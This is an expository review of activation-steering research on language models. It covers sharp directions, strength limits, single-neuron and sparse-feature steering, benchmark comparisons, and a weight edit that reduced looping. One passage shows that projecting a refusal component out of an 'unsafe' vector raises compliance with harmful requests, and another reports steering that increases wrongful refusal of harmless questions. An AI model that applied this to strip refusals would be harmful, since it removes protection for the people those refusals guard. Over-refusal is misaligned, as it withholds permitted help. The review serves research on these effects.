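Even on inputs where the direction is roughly right, a steering vector can contain a small component that does a lot of harm. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for such components by studying a model's sensitivity to changes in the vector. They chose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as the negative logarithm of its probability. They then estimated the curvature of this loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the steering vector moves in a given direction. In "sharp" directions, where the curvature is high, a small change to the vector can have a large effect.

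Suppose the curved part of the loss is 50x² + 0.5y² and the steering vector is (0.2, 1). The first coordinate accounts for only 4% of the vector's squared length but contributes 80% of this part of the loss (2 out of 2.5). Setting that coordinate to zero removes its contribution and barely changes the vector's direction, since (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.98 with the original.

Azizi and colleagues did the same with real steering vectors for four behaviours in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across layers, the 15 sharpest directions accounted for 1 to 5% of each vector's squared length. For three of the behaviours, they also compared the text that the models wrote with the original and corrected vectors, and the corrected vector did better in all 25 comparisons. The clearest improvement was in refusing harmful requests, where the original vector was meant to make the models more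 likely to refuse but had made them less likely to.

| Vector added | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 62% |
| Difference of means | 36–44% | 24–52% |
| Difference of means without its sharp part | 88–98% | 74–76% |

Adding the original vector had the wrong effect. Subtracting it instead raised refusals to 68% at one layer of Qwen, compared with 98% for the corrected vector, so the sharp part did harm whether the vector was added or subtracted. The correction didn't fix every behaviour, though. When Azizi and colleagues steered models to correct users' misconceptions, the corrected vector still made the models less honest than no steering, although it did so by less than the original vector.

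Their claim that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour is less secure. When they steered with the sharp part alone, they recorded the wrong effect on 53 to 100% of inputs, but random directions also gave the wrong effect on 60 to 86% of inputs in most conditions. They count an effect as wrong whenever the undesired token is more likely than the desired one, even if that was already true without steering. The comparisons of generated text are stronger evidence.

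Part of the harmful component may also be noise. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from 20 pairs of examples, far fewer than the 150 or so that Braun's vectors needed to become stable. With more examples, the harmful component might be smaller.

Steering also made Qwen wrongly refuse more harmless questions that look like harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. Removing the sharp part reduced this side effect but didn't eliminate it. On 100 such questions, Qwen wrongly refused 4% without steering, 16% with the original vector and 11% with the corrected one.

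### Limits on strength

Strengthening a weak push can help, but it soon makes the text worse. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the share of successful responses first rose with the steering strength and then fell. The concept was missing at low strengths, and the model stopped answering the prompt at high ones. For example, a model steered towards emojis and asked what machine learning is might add a few emojis to a normal answer at a good strength, but write a string of them at an excessive one.

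Bas and Novak also found that behaviours strengthened and then weakened as steering strength increased, although some formatting behaviours benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance only got worse, approaching zero at the highest strengths. Across all trials, steered responses averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted ones. So even responses that strongly showed the intended trait often failed to address the question. Vectors built from more examples tolerated higher strengths.

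One likely cause is interference between overlapping features, which does more harm as steering gets stronger. Another is the rescaling before each layer, which shrinks the original content as the steering vector grows. If the steering vector is at right angles to the original activation vector and 30% as long, the original content makes up 96% of the rescaled vector's length. This falls to 71% if the two are equally long, and to 32% if the steering vector is three times as long. The layer's input then consists mostly of the steering vector and contains much less of the user's question.

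The damage also builds up as the model writes, because each new token depends on the text produced so far as well as on the steering vector. Azizi and colleagues measured how much the steered model's next-token predictions differed from the unsteered model's. In Qwen, the difference roughly doubled over a response with the original vector and grew more slowly with the corrected one. Most multiple-choice tests measure only the first token, so they don't detect this buildup.

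No single strength avoids these problems for every concept and prompt. Fan and colleagues found that some concepts worked over a wide range of strengths, while for others a small increase took the output from unaffected to incoherent. The best strength also varied between prompts, though less than between concepts. When they used their classifier to choose up to 20 strengths for each prompt, they achieved about 98% of the success of trying every strength and generated 11% as much text.

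## Attempts at finer steering

Ordinary steering applies the same averaged vector to every prompt. For more precise control, researchers have removed unwanted parts of the vector, replaced it with a smaller unit such as a single neuron, or varied its strength according to what the model is processing. A finer method should produce the intended behaviour, leave related behaviours unchanged, and work on prompts not used to design it. Most studies test for the intended behaviour far more thoroughly than for other changes.

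### Neuron 7515

Chawla and Dhiman wanted a chatbot character that behaves like a "distant crush", warm at some times and guarded at others. They looked for one MLP neuron in Qwen3.5-4B that could control this:

1. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. One guarded answer to "Can we meet again soon?" begins "Maybe next week."
2. They ran all 16 replies through the model and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each reply.
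3. For each neuron, they averaged the differences between guarded and eager replies. They multiplied the result by the length of the neuron's output vector, because a neuron with a longer output vector has more effect on the stream.
4. They raised or lowered the activations of the top candidates while the model wrote new replies. Neuron 7515 in layer 9 worked best.

The amount they add to the neuron's activation at every token is

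Δa = d × m / ‖w_out‖

where *m* is the typical length of a residual vector after that layer, ‖w_out‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector, and *d* is the dose. If *m* is 20 and the output vector has a length of 0.5, a dose of 0.3 raises the activation by 12. This adds a vector of length 6 to the stream, which is 30% of 20.

A fixed dose is therefore ordinary steering with the neuron's output vector as *v*, and it changes nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. It differs in the source of the vector, because the search picks one of the model's existing output vectors instead of building a new one. The dose is also the same in every context, regardless of the neuron's gate.

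Three language models rated how distant each reply was, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), with no indication of which replies came from a steered model. Each average covers 27 replies, three to each of nine new prompts.

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
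| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Pushing neuron 7515 clearly produces the intended effect, and more of it than pushing a random neuron equally hard. But three random neurons are a small sample from a layer of 9,216, so we can't tell how unusual neuron 7515 is. A human reviewer who compared pairs of replies also tended to find the ones produced by pushing neuron 7515 more distant, but saw no difference in many pairs.

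The control can make the character more distant, but hardly any warmer. In six-turn conversations, Chawla and Dhiman switched the dose between 0.3 and −0.3. The replies' average distance ratings were 3.1 to 3.4 on the cool turns and 1.4 to 1.6 on the warm ones. The warm-turn ratings were about the same as without steering, because the unsteered character was already so eager that there was little room to make it warmer. On 24 planned changes of mood, the replies shifted in the intended direction 18 to 21 times, depending on the rater, compared with 7 to 9 times when steering a random neuron.

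Steering also had side effects. Coherence fell from about 4.9 out of 5 to between 4.2 and 4.6, and at a dose of 0.5 the replies became vaguer instead of colder. The character began avoiding arithmetic. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered model answered correctly in all three attempts, and models steered with random neurons did so in eight of nine. With neuron 7515 at a dose of 0.3, the model gave the answer in only one of three attempts, and its other replies included "Who cares about math". Every number it gave was correct, so steering made the model less likely to answer but did not impair its multiplication.

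This question was one of the nine prompts in the table, but it can't explain the main result. Even if the raters had scored both evasive replies as 5 instead of 1, the average would have risen by only 0.3.

On six ordinary assistant tasks without the character prompt, a dose of 0.5 lowered warmth from 3.28 to 2.78 and task quality only from 4.06 to 3.89. The neuron's effect thus depends heavily on the prompt. The study does not compare the neuron's output vector with a difference-of-means vector made from the same 16 replies, or with a prompt that asks for a guarded character. It therefore shows that the output vector of one neuron can steer this behaviour, but not that it does so more precisely than these alternatives.

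### Recipes from neuron catalogues

Before their own search, Chawla and Dhiman tried four neurons from Neuronary, a public catalogue of single-neuron recipes. In the chat character, the "Partner" neuron inserted words like "partner" without changing how the character related to the other person, and "Sleepy" added remarks about sleep. "Second Guesser" made the model repeat the prompt or drop the character, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense. These recipes weren't designed for a distant crush. A dose from one program may also be stronger or weaker in another, because each calibrates *m* on its own text. Still, the results suggest that a neuron's label does not reliably predict what it will do under a new prompt.

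The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how easily a large search can find striking effects. It pushed every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. In one, it said "I am a smallpox virus." The pushes were 50 to 125% of a typical residual vector's length, much stronger than those on neuron 7515.

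Even if no neuron had a stable connection to a persona, a search this large would find many neurons that produce a persona on a single prompt. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed just because the computer processed them in different batches. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in repeated runs. The library has no results for other prompts, so it's unclear from this data whether the smallpox neuron would have a related effect on a question about cooking.

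In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap choose neurons more carefully. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selects them using the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, an automated description of the neuron, and the words that its output vector promotes according to the J-lens. This requires no training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap report that the selected output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods. This makes steering vectors easier to obtain, but it doesn't make the steering finer, because vectors that work as well as trained methods could also have the same side effects.

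Their experiments on unlearning, which means training a model to forget selected knowledge, show why a narrow change needs more than one test. They studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them, so a lower score on a test of hazardous knowledge would make the change look narrower and more complete than it was.

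### Sparse features and AxBench

A sparse autoencoder is another source of ready-made steering vectors. A researcher finds a feature whose description fits the target and adds a multiple of its direction to the residual stream. Since many features have specific triggers, such as Arabic script, one might expect them to give specific control.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a large benchmark to compare such methods directly. The steered model answers general instructions, and a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept (*c*), follows the instruction (*i*) and reads as fluent text (*f*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

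score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a rating of 0 on any of the three makes the score 0. This method is stricter than the ordinary average that Robertson and colleagues used.

Prompting did best in the original comparison, and finetuning came second. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than even simple baselines such as the difference of means. This may be because researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it, and these descriptions often fail to predict what amplifying the feature will do. A preliminary result by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates* supports this explanation. They found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Choosing features by their outputs might therefore make them steer better than they did in the original comparison.

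### Removing what other concepts share

Averaged vectors have improved since 2025. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from the problem that a difference of means keeps accidental differences in topic, style or length. Their method uses examples of other concepts to find and remove them:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages. Subtract this overall average from the target's average to get a first steering vector.
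2. For any direction *u*, measure how far the target's examples lie from the overall average along *u*, and do the same for the other concepts. Give the direction the score S_target(u) − r × S_others(u), where each S is a mean squared distance and *r* sets how strongly to penalise what the others share.
3. Keep the *k* directions with the highest scores, all at right angles to one another.
4. Project the first steering vector onto those directions and discard the rest of it.

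Suppose most of the examples of humour are about sport. The ordinary vector will then push the model towards both humour and sport. If the examples of other concepts also vary in how much they involve sport, the sport direction gets a low score, and the projection removes most of it.

Xenos and colleagues tested this case with training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. Without the projection, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306. With the projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was 0.543. Removing the topic direction by hand, using the correct topic labels, gave 0.583, so the projection achieved most of that improvement without the labels.

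They then compared methods on AxBench and on tests of personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, from 0 to 2 for AxBench and from 0 to 100 for the others:

| Method | AxBench | Personality | Emotion | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompt | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
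| With shared directions removed | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |

In all three models that Xenos and colleagues tested, the new vectors beat prompting on every test except AxBench. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because they tuned the steering settings separately for each concept but used a short standard instruction as the prompt. On AxBench, tuning by concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points. They chose the settings by cross-validation, testing them on prompts that had played no part in the choice, so the gains extend to new prompts of the same kind.

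The gains also lasted through longer conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 93% to 80%, compared with 91% to 71% for a system prompt and 36% to 10% for a difference of means, which got the model stuck repeating itself. This test covered only five concepts.

The ratings cover the target concept, fluency and relevance, but not neighbouring concepts, so a vector for joy could also make a model more agreeable without lowering its score. The method may also discard something the target needs if some of the other concepts are closely related to it. Scores on AxBench were highest with 20 other concepts and declined with 50, which might be an early sign of this.

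### Taking a vector apart

The projection discards shared components without identifying them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, try to name the components so that a researcher can choose which to keep. They pair each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder with only 16 entries on these differences, steer the model with each entry separately, and have a language model describe how the responses change.

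In one experiment, the positive texts were answers to medical research questions and the negative texts were general instructions and answers. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the ordinary difference of means introduced subjects that varied between responses, including immune signalling, mouse models and fuel consumption in heavy traffic. At one layer, the autoencoder split the vector into components for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and diseases.

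To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 responses, then averaged the similarity between those names. For the medical vectors, the parts were more consistent (0.33 to 0.46 on average) than the whole vector (0.14 to 0.21). The same was true of a second set of vectors, built from unsafe and safe answers, except in layer 13 of Qwen. There, the whole vector was more consistent (0.50) than its average part (0.44) because it was almost entirely about cyberattacks.

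These averages cover only the two to seven parts per vector that passed a filter requiring each part to steer in line with its description. Hiramatsu and colleagues put randomly chosen differences between single tokens through the same filter and found that filtering accounted for some of the improvement. In most settings, the autoencoder still gave more usable directions and more consistent ones.

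The most direct test of finer control was to remove one part and see what changed. The "unsafe" vector should make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but some of its parts made the model call the request illegal or withhold details. Unsafe requests often get refusals, so the vector had picked up both. To remove a refusal direction *r* from the vector *v*, with both scaled to length 1, they computed

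v − (v · r) r

and rescaled the result to its old length. They measured how fully the models complied with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and layer | No steering | Unsafe vector | Refusal part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

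The change is large in one setting, modest in another and negligible in Llama's later layer. Part of it may come from the rescaling, which slightly strengthens what remains. If *v* has a cosine of 0.6 with *r*, the rest of the vector grows by 25%. Even so, the result at Qwen's layer 13 is hard to explain unless the original vector contained two components with opposing effects. Azizi and colleagues also found that removing a small part of a vector can restore its intended effect, but their method doesn't show what that part represents.

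### Values whose vectors overlap

Behaviours that usually occur together, such as following different company values, are harder to separate. Mittal and colleagues found that the ordinary steering vectors for such values are nearly identical, and they think the examples are the cause. Each pair of examples usually has one response that follows all the relevant values and one that violates all of them, so every value's vector contains the same general difference between compliance and violation.

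Their alternative changes one value at a time. The model answers a workplace scenario twice, once with a prompt that lists every relevant value and once with a prompt that leaves out the target value. A language model then checks that the first response follows the target value, that the second doesn't, and that both follow at least half of the other values. Few pairs pass these checks; for Qwen2.5-7B, 384 of about 2,965 remained, spread over 21 values.

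The new vectors overlap much less. The average size of the cosine between two values' vectors fell from 0.94 to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.91 to 0.10 in Mistral-7B, and from 0.94 to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini. Mittal and colleagues then averaged all the pairs into one vector and measured how often a response followed every value relevant to its scenario.

| Method | Qwen | Mistral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
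| None | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Finetuning | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| New vector | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| New vector and prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The combination did best in all three models, but its advantage over the prompt alone was not statistically significant in Qwen or Mistral. In Phi, the gain appeared with steering at layer 16 but not at layer 27.

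These scores measure general compliance, because the same vector is used for every scenario. To get finer control from the separate vectors, Mittal and colleagues also built a vector for each scenario using only the values relevant to it. Compared with the closest version that used all 21 values, this raised compliance by 2 points in Mistral but lowered it by 1 to 2 points in Qwen and Phi.

They also tested directly whether values could be steered independently. They steered towards one value, then divided the average change in compliance with that value by the average size of the change in compliance with the others. Precise control would give a ratio well above 1. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. With only 16 scenarios per value, chance variation makes the changes in other values look larger than they are. But compliance with the target value went down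 on average in Qwen and Mistral.

Making vectors less similar therefore isn't enough to make their effects independent. Later layers can combine the vectors' effects in unexpected ways, as with Hewitt's two vectors whose sum produced an unrelated task. The behaviours may also overlap. An employee who reports a mistake shows both integrity and accountability, so steering towards one will often produce the other, whatever the angle between the vectors.

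### A push that depends on the activations

All these methods add the same vector at every token, whether or not it helps there. A widely discussed experiment from November 2026 turned out to involve a more flexible kind of steering. According to *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026), researchers at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics by editing its weights directly. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

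The model's main problem was getting stuck repeating itself. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that the residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when the model is looping, and that Astra edited two layers so that what they add to the stream points the opposite way. The share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction *v* with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. One can see how a weight edit does this by looking at the neurons' output vectors. Suppose the edit changes the output vector of each neuron *j* from wⱼ to wⱼ + sⱼv. When the neurons have activations a₁, a₂ and so on, the layer adds what it used to add plus

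(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …) v

The numbers sⱼ determine which activations strengthen the push. If two neurons have *s* values of −2 and −0.5, activations of 3 and 1 give a push of −6.5*v*, while activations of 0.2 and 0 give only −0.4*v*. If the first pair of activations is typical of looping and the second of normal reasoning, the edit pushes hard only when the model is looping.

To find *v*, Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, much as a researcher would for an ordinary steering vector. Wang and colleagues found that these artificial examples worked substantially better than Qwen's real answers. They improved the result further by keeping *v* fixed and training the list of *s* values, which they call a sensing vector.

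It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from letting the strength vary. Barry reports that a steering vector can have the same effect as the edit. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradients to select and adjust anywhere from 140 to 139,750 weights. The changes were concentrated on channels whose values hardly vary. If a channel is always close to 5, changing the weights that multiply it adds nearly the same vector every time. Syed confirmed that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as an edit limited to those channels.

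The table gives the share of MATH-500 problems that the model finished and answered correctly in Syed's runs, with the full limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Edit | Finished and correct |
|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1% |
| Syed's edit at full strength | 45.6–45.7% |
| Syed's edit at half strength | 46.7% |
| Astra's edit and Syed's at half strength | 62.2% |

At shorter limits, up to about 16,000 tokens, Syed's edit did better than Astra's, scoring 39.5% against 6.7% at 4,096 tokens. The edits also differ in their directions, layers and training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the strength. But their combined score shows that they aren't just two ways of making the same change.

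According to Barry, scores also rose on other tests, from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. But looping had been lowering all these scores, so the gains don't show whether the edit harms the model when it isn't looping. A better check would be to run the edited model with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44 to 52% on MATH-500 with thinking off, so the edit mostly removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. On Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.
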